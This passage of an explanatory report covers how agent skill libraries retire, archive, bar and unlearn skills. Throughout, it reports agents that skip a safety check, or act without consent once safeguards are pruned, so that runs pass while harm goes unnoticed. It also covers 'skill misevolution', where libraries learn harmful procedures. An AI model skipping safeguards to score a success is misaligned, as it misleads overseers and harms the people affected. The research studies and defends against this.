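The experiment therefore found no difference between the rules in how well the agent performed afterwards, but it doesn't show that the deletions were harmless. The unaided-score rule affected only 17 of the 81 tasks, and the data are consistent with an average loss of up to about 11 points on those tasks.

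### Limits of a verdict

A verdict for one model can be wrong for another. In *Beyond Gain*, the verdicts for the four models conflicted on 37% of the skills. The verdicts for any two models differed on 14% to 23% of the skills, while repeating one model's runs changed only 5% to 9% of its verdicts, so chance explains only part of the difference. Depending on the rule and the model, 19% to 32% of the skills retired for one model still worked for another. A maintainer who changes the model therefore has to remeasure the score without the skill, although reusing the tasks and the earlier validity checks reduces the cost by 61%.

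All four models have open weights, so the results may differ for the leading closed ones. The researchers had also dropped 859 of the original 3,000 skills because Qwen3.6-27B found their tasks too easy. Many of those skills were probably internalised, so an ordinary library may contain a larger share of skills that a model can do without than the tested set did.

The grader was the same Qwen model that did the tasks in the main analysis. A second grader agreed with its retirement verdict on 91.4% of sampled runs. But when Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 99 requirements for skills near the threshold, it found no support for 9% of the full marks it could check. The researchers estimate that such errors raise scores near the threshold by about 0.1, which could easily change a verdict.

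The score also measures results more than methods, because it leaves out requirements to follow the skill's procedure. Shaposhnikov and colleagues graded the two separately on about 1,000 tasks. Without the skill, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.3 out of 100 for reaching the goal but 59.8 for following the skill's method. With the skill, the second score rose to 88.0. Anthropic similarly distinguishes skills that add an ability, which better models may no longer need, from skills that record how a team wants its work done, such as its criteria for reviewing a confidentiality agreement. Without the skill, a model may write a good review that doesn't apply the team's criteria.

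### When the missing instruction is a safeguard

The unaided score doesn't measure whether the skill, or the model's own way of doing the task, is safe. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) shows how a safeguard can look like an unnecessary instruction. The study used twelve skills for devices such as door locks, microphones and cameras. One, for a living-room camera, explained how to start a video stream but also required recent consent from everyone in the home.

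For each of four models, the researchers removed one instruction at a time and left it out if the model could still complete permitted tasks. This removed 94.5% to 97.9% of the instructions, depending on the model. In 31 of the 48 combinations of skill and model, no instructions remained, which amounts to retiring the skill.

They then repeated the requests in a simulation, but changed one fact so that the action was no longer allowed. In the camera example, the same person asked for the same stream, but a resident had not consented. Of the 432 requests, 38 led to an unauthorised action with the full skills and 265 with the shortened ones. Each of the twelve shortened skills led to at least one. GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6 made no such mistakes with the full skills, but made 43 and 58 with the shortened ones, out of 108 requests each.

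The original tests could not reveal the problem because they contained only permitted requests. Zhan and colleagues therefore propose removing instructions only if the success rate on permitted tasks falls by no more than 10 points and the agent carries out none of the forbidden actions in the test.

The unaided-score rule has the same gap when applied to the sales report skill. In the earlier example, the agent passed 70% of the months without the skill, so the rule would keep the skill even though it is unsafe. A later model might skip the reconciliation check even without the skill and pass 90%. The rule would then retire the skill, but the agent would still send out reports with unreconciled figures.

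## Should a retired skill be archived, deleted or barred from returning?

After retiring a skill, the maintainer has to decide what to do with its file and whether the agent may write the same skill again. Archiving keeps the file so that someone can restore it, which isn't possible after deletion unless a backup exists. The maintainer can also bar the skill, so that the system rejects new skills that match it.

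### Archiving unused skills

Hermes Agent archives unused skills with a background program called the Curator. According to Nous Research's documentation page *Curator*, the program runs at most once a week, after the agent has been idle for two hours. By default, it marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and moves it to an archive folder after 30. A later passage on the page gives 30 and 90 days instead. Those were probably the earlier defaults, since CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* shows them in a hands-on test.

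The Curator applies these limits without checking whether a skill works. It skips any skill that the user has pinned or that a scheduled job refers to, even if the job is paused. It also leaves never-used skills in place until they are at least 14 days old. A pin prevents archiving and deletion, but the agent can still edit a pinned skill.

Much of a library may fall outside these rules. The Curator manages skills that the agent wrote during background reviews. It doesn't manage skills the agent wrote at a user's request unless the user hands them over. In the documentation's example, it manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone.

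A model can also merge overlapping skills into broader ones. Nous Research leaves this off by default because it uses many model calls and makes large changes to the library. CodeCut tried it in preview mode with three extra data-cleaning skills, and the model proposed merging them into a fourth with a different name. Before a real merge, the Curator saves a copy of the active library. The user can restore that copy with one command, or a single archived skill with another. Neither Nous Research nor CodeCut reports whether archiving improves the agent's work.

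### SELM's graveyard

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe a system that moves weak skills to a "graveyard". Each skill has a utility score, which follows the average reward, from 0 to 1, on the tasks that used it:

new utility = 0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × latest average reward

SELM retires a skill when its utility drops below 0.05 or its confidence score drops to zero. The confidence score rises or falls by one when a model that has analysed the runs votes for or against the skill.

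The utility limit is lenient. Under this limit, SELM would retire a skill with a utility of 0.44 only after five updates in a row with no reward, since 0.44 × 0.6⁵ is about 0.03. A skill that steadily earned a reward of 0.10 would never fall to the limit. In the one library whose history Hu and colleagues report, SELM retired three skills, all because of the model's votes.

SELM rejects any new skill that has the same name as one in its graveyard of retired skills. It checks only for an exact name match, so the same instructions can return under a different name, and even a corrected skill needs a new name. The graveyard holds at most 50 skills, so a long-running system would eventually have to drop some names, which the agent could then use again.

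Without the graveyard, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on spreadsheet tasks fell from 56.5% to 50.4%. This result covers only one benchmark and one model, and it doesn't separate the benefit of retiring weak skills from the benefit of blocking their names.

### Harmful and outgrown skills in TrackRL

TrackRL, the training system from Zhu and colleagues, permanently bars skills that it removes as harmful. It converts each new skill into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares that embedding with those of the barred skills and all active skills. The new skill can enter the library only if its similarity to each of them is below 0.90, where 1 is the maximum.

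TrackRL treats a skill as outgrown if it no longer raises the success rate and the model does well when the system withholds it. The estimated success rate without the skill, minus two standard errors, must be at least 50% and at least the model's usual rate on that type of task without skills. TrackRL removed one skill this way after 39 of the 160 training steps, when the estimate had risen to 97%. It doesn't bar outgrown skills from returning. If the model later forgets how to do such tasks, its new failures can lead the system to write the skill again.

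When training started from the base model, TrackRL retired only 14 skills as outgrown and deleted 497, most of them to limit the library's size. When the model had first trained on demonstrations, TrackRL retired 33 skills as outgrown and deleted only nine as harmful or duplicate.

When tested without skills, the trained model succeeded on 53.1% of household tasks if no skills had been removed, compared with 72.7% for the full system. Keeping every skill may have left the model dependent on them. But this experiment turned off every form of removal at once, so it can't show whether barring skills from returning or allowing them to return made any difference.

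### Keeping retired skills as drafts

In EvoMoSkill, a new specialised skill starts as a candidate. If it passes its tests, it becomes an apprentice and the agent begins using it in tasks. Feedback from those tasks leads to further revisions, and the skill can then become established. If its success rate shows a lasting decline, the system retires it.

A retired skill is kept as an unfinished draft in the memory of the model that writes revisions, but the agent no longer receives it during tasks. A revised version can return if it passes the admission tests, and a skill that repeatedly fails them has to wait before another attempt.

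Feng and colleagues trained the system again without some of these steps, using three models on three benchmarks:

| Version | Average change in score (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never retires a skill | −9.7 | −16.1 to −3.0 |
| Retires skills but doesn't reuse their drafts | −7.2 | −11.9 to −3.7 |

These two comparisons isolate retirement better than those for SELM and TrackRL, and all nine scores fell in each. The second row also supports keeping retired skills, because their text helped the system write better ones. But the libraries could hold only four to seven specialised skills, depending on the benchmark, so one bad skill probably mattered more than it would in a library of hundreds.

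The table compares the rules in the four systems:

| System | Trigger | Evidence | Way back | Protection against return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curator | 30 days without use | Date of last use | Restore command | None |
| SELM | Low utility or confidence | Rewards and a model's votes | None | Blocks the exact name |
| TrackRL, harmful | Skill lowers success | At least ten randomised comparisons | None | Blocks similar skills permanently |
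| TrackRL, outgrown | No benefit, and high success without it | The same comparisons | System can write it again | None |
| EvoMoSkill | Lasting decline | Repeated runs on fixed tasks | Revised draft | Admission tests, then a wait after repeated failures |

### A vital skill that is rarely used

Suppose the invented company's agent uses a skill for the annual accounts every January. If the agent last uses it on 10 January, the Curator can archive it from 9 February. The next January, the agent will work without the skill unless someone restores it. The older 90-day limit would only have delayed archiving until April.

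Even the monthly sales report skill could be archived too early. If the agent uses it on 1 March and next needs it on 1 April, the skill reaches the 30-day limit on 31 March. A Curator run that day would archive it the day before the agent needs it.

Disuse is less of a problem in the other systems. SELM updates a skill's utility only when the agent uses the skill, and TrackRL can't remove a skill before it has had ten comparisons. EvoMoSkill tests skills on fixed tasks, which helps if those tasks include the annual accounts.

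*Cortex* (2026) classes a skill that never triggers as unmeasured. It contrasts this with SkillReducer, a tool for shortening skills, which treats never triggering as a sign that the skill is obsolete. The *Cortex* approach is safer when the skill's task may not have come up yet.

A maintainer using the Curator can pin the annual accounts skill. A more general safeguard is to run a skill's regression tests with the skill disabled before archiving it, as Yi and colleagues' system does before deleting one. If no active skill is a good match for a task, the agent could also search the descriptions of archived skills and ask the maintainer whether to restore one.

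### A harmful skill that returns under a new name

Suppose a maintainer retires the sales report skill because it skips the reconciliation check. The next time the totals disagree, the agent switches off the check unprompted and sends the report. The scorer records a success, and the evolution method saves the procedure as a new skill called "deadline-reporting".

The Curator has no rule against this, and SELM's block fails because the new skill has a different name. TrackRL compares the content, but only with skills that its tests found harmful. The old skill raised the agent's score, so those tests would not have found it harmful.

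Even if the maintainer added the old skill to the list by hand, the similarity check could still make mistakes. *SkillCenter* (2026) tested seven embedding models on 216,938 skills at a similarity threshold of 0.9. Depending on the model, 49% to 93% of the skills were flagged as near-duplicates. When the researchers read the most similar pairs, they found related but distinct skills. A smaller library offers fewer chances of a close match, but a bar at this threshold could still reject useful skills.

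It could also reject the corrected version of a skill. The harmful version of the sales skill has the agent skip a failed comparison, while the corrected version has it stop and ask the finance team. The rest of the file is identical, so the two may well count as the same skill.

Barring the behaviour avoids both problems. The maintainer can keep a test in which the sales total and the ledger disagree, and require every new reporting skill to pass it before entering the library. The test would reject a reworded copy of the old procedure but let the corrected skill in. The maintainer also has to fix the scorer, or the evolution method will keep saving the procedure.

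### A good skill barred after an unlucky trial

Even an accurate rule will bar some good skills. Suppose a library has 1,000 skills, 50 of them harmful, and the rule bars 80% of the harmful skills and 2% of the good ones. It then bars 40 harmful skills and 19 good ones, so about a third of the barred skills are good.

If the maintainer gave all 59 skills a second trial on new tasks, the same rule would readmit about 19 of the good ones and about eight of the harmful ones. If the harmful ones could leak customer data, the maintainer should require a confirmed repair before readmitting any of the 59.

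A permanent bar can also outlast the evidence for it. TrackRL reduces the weight of old comparisons by 2% at each training step because the model is changing, so after 100 steps a comparison has 13% of its original weight (0.98¹⁰⁰). But a skill that TrackRL barred because of that comparison stays barred, even if the improved model could now use it well. For ordinary failures, a maintainer could set a review date or repeat the trial whenever the model changes.

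*SkillForge* (2026) tries to prevent wrongful retirement. It requires more uses before retiring a skill newly written from past runs than before retiring a revised version of an existing skill. It must also demote a "stable" skill to "active" before retiring it, but it can do both in the same cycle, which weakens this safeguard.

### Why old versions are worth keeping

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, recommends recording where each skill came from and how it changed, partly so that people can undo bad edits. The history also helps them repair the damage. If the finance team discovers one false sales report, finding the others requires the old versions of the skill, the dates when each was active and the trajectories of the runs that used them.

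Old versions are also useful for testing. A maintainer who writes a test to catch the skipped check can first run it on the faulty version to confirm that the version fails.

Hermes Agent keeps a log of every change to a skill, recording whether the user, the agent or the Curator made it and what the files contained before and after. A user can reverse one change, including a deletion, without affecting other skills. But if Hermes can't write the log entry, it makes the change anyway. Once the log exceeds 5 MB, Hermes may discard the oldest entries, so a company that needs a long audit trail has to change that setting.

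TrackRL records the statistics behind each decision as well as its edits, so someone else can check later why it removed a skill and whether the removal was justified, which they couldn't judge from the edits alone.

### Archives that the agent can still read

Hermes Agent keeps its archive in a subfolder of its skills folder. CodeCut notes that Hermes stops loading an archived skill but leaves its files on disk. An agent that can search those files could find the old sales procedure while looking for help with a report, follow it, and save it again as a new skill. Developers could prevent this by keeping the archive where the agent can't access it and having a person or a separate program restore skills from it.

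In EvoMoSkill, the agent doesn't see drafts, but the model that writes revisions does, and it could copy an unsafe step from one into the next version. If a maintainer retired a skill because it was unsafe, its draft should come with a record of the reason and a test for the unsafe step.

Sensitive data shouldn't stay in an archive. Zhu and colleagues point out that skills come from records of past runs, so they can contain any sensitive data those runs handled. If a skill contains a customer's bank details, archiving it only changes where they are stored. In Hermes Agent, even the command that purges old archives first saves a recoverable copy in the change history. To erase the details, the maintainer also has to delete that copy, any backups, and any other skills the agent copied them into.

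## Does deleting a skill remove its influence?

If the invented company deletes its monthly sales report skill, the quarterly skill copied from it will still skip the reconciliation check. Everything else the agent produced using the monthly skill also remains, and some of that material can bring the behaviour back.

| Where influence survives | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skills made from the deleted one | The quarterly report skill | Rebuild or delete them |
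| Summaries and notes | A note says that small mismatches are harmless | Rewrite them from other sources |
| Cached outputs | The agent reuses a stored, unreconciled total | Recalculate them |
| The current session | The agent has read the skill and planned its next steps | Restart or rewind the session |
| Records of past runs | The evolution method reads the March run and writes the skill again | Withhold those runs |
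| Model weights | A developer trained the model on runs that followed the skill | Retrain the model or use machine unlearning |

None of these remedies can recall a report that the agent has already sent.

### Tracing what came from a skill

A maintainer could search for text that resembles the deleted skill, but would miss anything that expresses the same idea in other words. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a chatbot conversation in which a user mentions living in Paris. After the user deletes the messages that state this, two later replies still contain enough clues to work out the city. In another example, Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its list of saved memories but later repeated it because the fact was still in the chat history.

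Ohrimenko's remedy is a lineage graph, which links each reply to every message the model was shown when writing it. To delete a message, the system also deletes every reply linked to it, directly or through other replies. This rule is strict because it deletes a reply even if the model didn't use the message. If the model is always shown the previous exchange, deleting one message means deleting everything after it. The system therefore shows the model only the most relevant past messages, at most five in the experiments.

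Skills make this harder because the agent sees every installed skill's description in every run. Under the strict rule, every run since the skill was installed would count as affected. Counting only the runs in which the agent opened the skill would miss the osmosis that Tank and Nama described.

### How MemoRepair repairs a library

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, apply the same idea to an agent's records, cached outputs, summaries and skills. An arrow in their graph means that the agent used one item to make another. The graph also links items with similar meanings, but MemoRepair uses those links only for search. When someone deletes or corrects an item, or a tool's interface changes, the system goes through five steps:

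1. It follows the arrows from the invalid item and withdraws everything they reach, so that the agent can't use any of it during the repair.
2. It looks for a way to rebuild each withdrawn item from sources that are still valid. It can recalculate a cached output, have a model rewrite a summary or skill, or adjust the weights of a trained component. Items with no valid way back stay withdrawn.
3. It chooses which of the possible repairs are worth their cost.
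4. It carries them out in order, repairing each source before the items that depend on it.
5. It returns an item to use only if the item passes its checks and the system has also repaired every affected source it needs.

Without the first step, repairs took about half as long, but the agent could use all the outdated items in the meantime. The checks in the last step have to cover both format and behaviour. Format checks alone passed 88.6% of faulty replacements and regression tests alone passed 29.8%, while the full set of checks passed none.

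### Choosing what to rebuild

In the third step, MemoRepair chooses the set of repairs with the highest total of:

value − λ × cost

The constant λ sets the weight of cost. The system can choose an item only if the item can be repaired and the system also chooses every withdrawn item the repair depends on.

As an invented example, suppose the agent made four items from a supplier's price list, the finance team later corrects the list, and λ is 0.5.

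| Item | Depends on | Value | Cost | Value − 0.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount summary | – | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Quotation skill | Discount summary | 5 | 4 | +3 |
| Cost forecast | – | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| Ordering skill | Cost forecast | 6 | 6 | +3 |

Only the two skills are worth rebuilding on their own, but neither can be rebuilt without its source. The discount summary and quotation skill together score −2 + 3 = +1, so the system rebuilds both. The cost forecast and ordering skill together score −4 + 3 = −1, so both stay withdrawn, even though the ordering skill has the highest value of the four. Rebuilding all four would score 0.

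A person can check all 16 combinations of four items, but 40 items have more than a trillion. Zhao and colleagues show that finding the best combination is equivalent to splitting a network in two by cutting the links with the smallest total weight. Known algorithms solve that problem exactly and quickly. A simpler method, which picked items by their ratio of value to cost, restored fewer items in all six comparisons.

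### What MemoRepair restored and what it lost

Zhao and colleagues tested deletions, corrections and interface changes on two benchmarks, one for tool use and one for long-term memory. Six existing memory systems, which don't track which items were derived from which, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent, while MemoRepair left none. MemoRepair restored more than 91% as many items as attempting every possible repair, using 57% to 76% of the resources.

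The result is zero because the system withdraws everything the graph connects to the invalid item, so it depends on the graph being complete. When the researchers removed 1% of the arrows, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One missing arrow can hide an item and everything made from it. The common skill format doesn't record lineage, so a maintainer of an existing library may have no graph to start from.

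Many of the withdrawn items were also never restored. Depending on the benchmark and the kind of change, MemoRepair restored 5.1% to 45.1% of the items it considered repairing. Attempting every repair would have restored at most 48.8%. The restoration rate was lowest for deletions on the long-term memory benchmark, because most of the affected items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. A maintainer who deletes a skill that many others depend on will probably lose some of those as well.

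The benefit to the agent's work is less clear. MemoRepair had a better task score than withdrawing everything, but that score is calculated from the number of missing and outdated items each task relied on, so it doesn't measure whether the agent completed more tasks.

### Tests of deletion in agents

Several experiments have tested whether an agent can still use information after someone deletes its source. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted secret codes in 50 chat histories. The system stored both the original messages and summaries of their key facts. After the researchers deleted the codes from the original messages only, two models still revealed 21% and 22% of them from the summaries. One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, revealed codes at the same rate as with no deletion. Either rewriting the summaries from the cleaned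 messages or removing the codes directly from the summaries brought the rate to zero.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents. One agent received a secret, wrote a summary that included it and then lost the original record. The other went through the same process with a neutral message. When asked one direct question, the first agent gave the exact secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of secret. The second agent never did, which rules out guessing as an explanation.

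In another test, memory held only the separate parts of the secret and a public rule for joining them, yet three models reconstructed the full secret in 62% to 99% of cases. Deleting or rebuilding every item derived from the original record prevented this, but the researchers had given the system a complete history of what each item was derived from. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the secret again did not stop it from revealing what was already in memory.

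Their results also show how a faulty test can make deletion look successful. With one answer format, the scoring program recorded no cases in which the model Mistral recovered the secret, although Mistral's replies contained it in 77 of 104 cases. The program looked for the answer in a different field from the one the prompt had requested.

### Clearing the current session

Deleted information can also remain in an agent's current session. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, deleted items from an agent's long-term memory after the agent had used them in answers, summaries or plans. The agent still revealed or used the item in 86% to 100% of sessions, depending on the test set, which was exactly as often as without the deletion. Telling the agent to forget the item did not remove it either. The researchers tried six kinds of question, and in every session at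 least one of them drew out the item.

The most relevant test for skills measured what the agent did rather than what it said. A user ruled out one of two similar providers, then withdrew that preference. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. When the researchers deleted the user's original statement but kept the agent's own notes, the agent avoided the provider 80% of the time. It never mentioned the preference, so a search for the deleted words would not have detected the remaining influence.

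Yao and colleagues' solution, selective replay, rewinds the session to just before the item appeared and repeats the later steps without it. If a session has T steps and the item entered at step τ, the number of steps to repeat is:

T − τ + 1

For an item that entered at step 31 of a 40-step session, this means repeating 10 steps instead of 40. The replayed sessions behaved like full restarts but recomputed about one-ninth as many tokens. A skill's description is present from the first step, so removing the description's influence as well would require a full restart.

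Selective replay assumes that later inputs would have been the same without the item. It also can't undo actions outside the session or changes to the model's weights.

### Can an agent rebuild a deleted procedure?

Most of these tests used facts, codes or preferences. Procedures differ because a model may invent the same procedure without having seen the deleted skill. An agent has almost no chance of guessing a random code it never received, but an agent under a deadline could easily think of switching off a failing check.

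In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed skills from an agent's official list but left related material in places such as archives, transcripts and memory. In all 88 test cases, the skill could be rebuilt or put back into use from what remained. They had designed the cases to contain enough material for this, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Their defence cleans up the leftover material and watches for attempts to turn what remains into a working skill. It reduced successful cases from 88 to 10. In a separate test of 128 legitimate tasks that resembled restoring a skill, the success rate fell from 84.4% without the defence to 74.2% with it. A stricter version blocked most of the tasks, which cut the success rate to 18.8%.

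### Skills absorbed into weights

Deleting a skill file has little effect if training has already taught the model to behave as the skill instructed. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes the usual way to teach a model this behavior deliberately. The model performs tasks with the skill in its input, and developers then train it on those runs with the skill removed. *SIRI* (2026) discards the skill library after this training.

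Lu and colleagues' model scored 87.9% on household tasks without its skills and 86.3% with them, so deleting the skill files at that point would not have removed what it had learned. Leaving a skill's text in the training examples also does not make the behaviour depend on that text. In *AutoMaster* (2026), models trained with the instructions left in did better on later tests without skills than models trained with the instructions taken out.

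The same thing can happen by accident when a developer trains a model on a log of successful runs. *SIRI* copies actions only from runs where the skills improved the result. That filter would exclude a useless skill, but not an unsafe one that raised the score.

### What machine unlearning promises

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning by comparison with a model trained without the unwanted data:

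distribution of models after unlearning = distribution of models trained without the data

The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two models trained on the same data can have different weights. Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be close in some specified sense, and its guarantees depend on further assumptions. Many practical methods offer no such guarantee and rely on tests of the finished model.

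Retraining from scratch without the data meets the exact standard but takes a lot of computation. Methods that need less usually train the model to do worse on what it should forget and to keep its other abilities. Xu and colleagues distinguish removing information from suppressing it. A model that refuses to answer may still hold the information, and further training, or storing its weights at lower precision, can sometimes bring the answer back.

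For a skill, the training data to leave out would include every run in which the agent followed it. Developers can't reliably identify those runs unless they recorded which skills each run used, so unlearning a skill from a model's weights also depends on those lineage records.

### Cleaning memory and weights together

In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a loop they call backflow, in which memory can supply information that the weights no longer hold and the weights can regenerate information deleted from memory. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found in tests that persistent memory let models regain access to knowledge that unlearning had targeted in their weights.

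Wang and colleagues clean the memory first so that later training doesn't relearn the information. Their system blocks the unwanted records from retrieval, traces what depends on them and removes items that have no other source. It then trains the model to respond to the questions it should forget like a network with random weights, which makes it uncertain instead of confidently wrong. Training on other questions protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

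Xu and colleagues report that in one test on medical questions, searches of the agent's memory no longer returned the deleted items, but the model still answered 73.0% of the supposedly forgotten questions correctly. It may have known some answers from other medical material, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much influence the deleted items still had.

Zhao and colleagues tested each half of the repair separately on a model trained to use tools. The last column shows how fully the model suppressed the material it was meant to forget.

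| What they repaired | Actions using outdated information | Suppression (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 8.7 |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7 |
| Stored items only | 0% | 12.5 |
| Both | 0% | 86.4 |

Neither repair could replace the other. Full retraining without the material scored 91.8 for suppression, so that is a fairer target for the combined repair than 100. Retraining took 8.4 times as much computing time as the unlearning method.

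### Removing a learned way of acting

In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang (2026) tried to remove particular sequences of actions from a model's weights. In their motivating example, which resembles an unsafe skill, a run completes its task but includes a harmful step, so training rewards the whole sequence.

Their method has the model attempt a task several times and adds the unwanted run to the group as if it were another attempt. The added run receives a lower reward than any of the real ones:

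reward for the unwanted run = lowest real reward − δ

Here δ is a small positive number. Training makes the unwanted sequence less likely, while the model continues to learn the task from the real attempts. The method also limits the penalty so that it doesn't overwhelm the rest of the training.

| Measure | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
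| Repeats the exact sequence | 33.9% | 1.4% | 19.4% | 3.9% |
| Similarity, as judged by a model | 83.0% | 60.5% | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| Completes the task | 91.5% | 88.4% | 68.1% | 76.2% |

The household figures cover tasks that require cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The shopping model is closer to the case of a retired skill because it was trained with SkillRL, which uses a skill library during training. Exact copies of old runs became rare for both models, but the new runs still resembled the old ones, especially in shopping. A model could therefore keep a harmful step and change only the steps around it.

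The similarity scores are hard to interpret, since there may be only a few sensible ways to clean an object. Shi and Wang also selected ordinary runs for removal, not runs with a known harmful step or runs traced to one skill, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can remove an unsafe procedure learned from a skill.

Successful sequences were harder to remove than failed ones. The model still exactly reproduced an average of nine of the 595 successful household runs, but none of the 55 failed ones. This suggests that unsafe skills may also be hard to remove, because agents save them for having worked.

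Xu and colleagues describe a related result for ToolDelete, a method for removing a model's learned ability to use particular tools. Like the action sequences, the ability weakened but did not disappear. Performance with the removed tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the other tools barely changed.

Keeping information out of the weights from the start makes deletion easier. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) tested a model designed to keep facts in an external database. Across 12,228 deletions, its weights supplied the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. A developer who expects to retire skills could keep them as files and leave the runs that used them out of the training data. But the test covered only facts, so it doesn't show that procedures would be as easy to keep separate.

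### A standard based on behaviour

Yao and colleagues define successful forgetting in a session by comparing the agent with an identical one that never saw the item. The same standard can apply to skills, so that after removal the agent should act like one that never had the skill. This requires removing any influence the skill left in other skills, notes or weights. The agent may still repeat the behaviour, since an agent that never had the skill might invent it on its own.

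A maintainer can build an approximate twin by starting with the library as it was before the skill was added, then adding the later skills that did not come from that skill. If the agent's model was trained on runs the skill affected, the twin also needs a model trained without those runs. Both agents then attempt the same new tasks in a copy of the company's systems, including tasks likely to prompt the old behaviour. The maintainer checks what both agents do as well as what they say.

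In an invented example, a skill taught an agent to email files without confirming the address. The agent skipped the confirmation in 45 of 50 test tasks before the skill was deleted and in 12 of 50 afterwards. The twin skipped it in 5 of 50. The remaining difference between the agent and the twin is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +28.5. The deletion clearly helped, but this test is too small to show whether the skill still has an effect. With 500 tasks each and the same rates, the interval would run from about 9 to 19 points, which would be good evidence that some influence remained.

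A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the agents are equivalent. The maintainer should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and run enough tasks to rule out a larger one.

The twin only estimates what would have happened without the skill, because the agent might have written different skills or received different requests. Xu and colleagues warn against assuming in a replay that every other action would have stayed the same. The twin can also be unsafe. In the email example, it skipped the confirmation in 10% of tasks even though it never had the skill, so complete unlearning would still leave a risk that the company has to control in another way.

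## How do unsafe procedures become entrenched as skills accumulate?

An unsafe procedure is easiest to remove just after an agent saves it, while it is in only one file. If nobody notices it, the agent follows it again, the evolution method edits the file around it, and other skills may borrow from it. In the sales example, this would happen in five steps:

| Step | In the sales example | Evidence |
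|---|---|---|
| The scorer passes an unsafe run | The March report arrives on time | Mostly assumed, because researchers chose what counted as a success |
| The evolution method saves the unsafe step with the useful ones | "Skip the check" enters the skill beside the export and template steps | Measured |
| Retrieval favours the skill because it works | The skill has the best record of any reporting skill | Agents do keep retrieving such skills, but the reason is inferred |
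| Later edits carry the step along | A new version improves the template and keeps step 3 | Measured for two combinations of agent and method |
| Other skills copy the step | The quarterly report skips the check too | Inferred from experiments on shared code |

### Following unsafe skills into later tasks

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, introduced the term skill misevolution and ran the most direct test of it. They wrote 525 tasks in 25 sequences of 21. In each sequence, the agent worked through nine tasks that led to something harmful and nine related harmless ones, in alternating groups of three. The evolution method updated the library after each group. The agent then did three new harmless tasks with the finished library. Every task began with a new conversation and a clean computer environment, so only the library carried over between tasks.

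The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and the open-source agent OpenClaw. They ran each with five evolution methods, and Hermes also with its built-in one, for a total of 21 combinations. They measured writing, retrieval and harm separately:

| What happened | Combinations (out of 21) |
|---|---|
| The library contained an unsafe skill | 21 |
| The agent retrieved an unsafe skill in the final harmless tasks | 19 |
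| The agent caused harm in those tasks | 15 |

Models made these judgments. A second judge, from a different company, found harm in 14 combinations instead of 15. On a sample of 450 runs, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93.6% of the time.

Agents using EvoSkill caused harm in 25.3% to 30.7% of the final tasks, depending on the agent. Agents using SkillOpt caused harm in none of them, and the rate for agents with no skills was close to zero.

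In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent also completed more of the final tasks than it did without a library, so a maintainer who tracked only completed tasks would have concluded that the library was working.

These rates don't measure how often skill misevolution happens in ordinary use, because half of the tasks the agents learned from were harmful. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the 21 combinations are weak evidence of how other models would behave.

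### How much harmful experience it takes

In a control experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones and kept everything else the same. The average rate of harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed (52.9% and 50.1%). Most of the harm therefore came from what the agents had done in the harmful tasks, not from the practice of saving skills.

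They also stopped two of the combinations at different points and ran the final tasks with the library as it was at each point. The table shows the averages for Claude Code with AutoSkill and for Hermes with its own method.

| Harmful tasks so far | Harm in the final tasks | Final tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 34.0% | 56.7% |
| 9 | 41.3% | 56.7% |

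The first three harmful tasks caused most of the increase. They also brought nearly all of the improvement in completed tasks, which suggests that the agents learned the useful and unsafe parts of the work together.

The absolute rates in this table are harder to trust than the jump. The agents in the first row had empty skill libraries, yet they caused harm in 16.0% of tasks, compared with almost none in the main experiment. After the same number of harmful tasks, Claude Code with AutoSkill ended at 34.7% here but 16.0% in the main experiment.

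### Does a procedure have to succeed before an agent saves it?

The sales report skill entered the library because a scorer passed the March run. Only some of the methods that Mao and colleagues tested depend on a score in this way. SkillsVote learns only from successful runs, and SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it raises the score. For both, the researchers counted a completed harmful task as a success. AutoSkill, SkillClaw and Hermes's own method learn from both successful and failed runs.

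EvoSkill learns only from failures. In a harmful task, the agent "failed" if it refused or did not complete the harm, so the method could treat caution as a problem to fix. EvoSkill led to harm with all four agents. An agent can therefore save an unsafe procedure because it worked or because a safer run scored badly.

This experiment deliberately rewarded harm, which no sensible company would do, but a scorer that can't detect the harm gives the evolution method the same signal.

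### Why later edits leave the step in place

Mao and colleagues found that later harmless work did not remove the unsafe steps from the skill library. They changed the order of the tasks for the same two combinations. When all the harmful tasks came first, the library then went through three updates based only on harmless work, but the agents still caused harm in 44.7% of the final tasks, compared with 42.7% when the harmful tasks came last.

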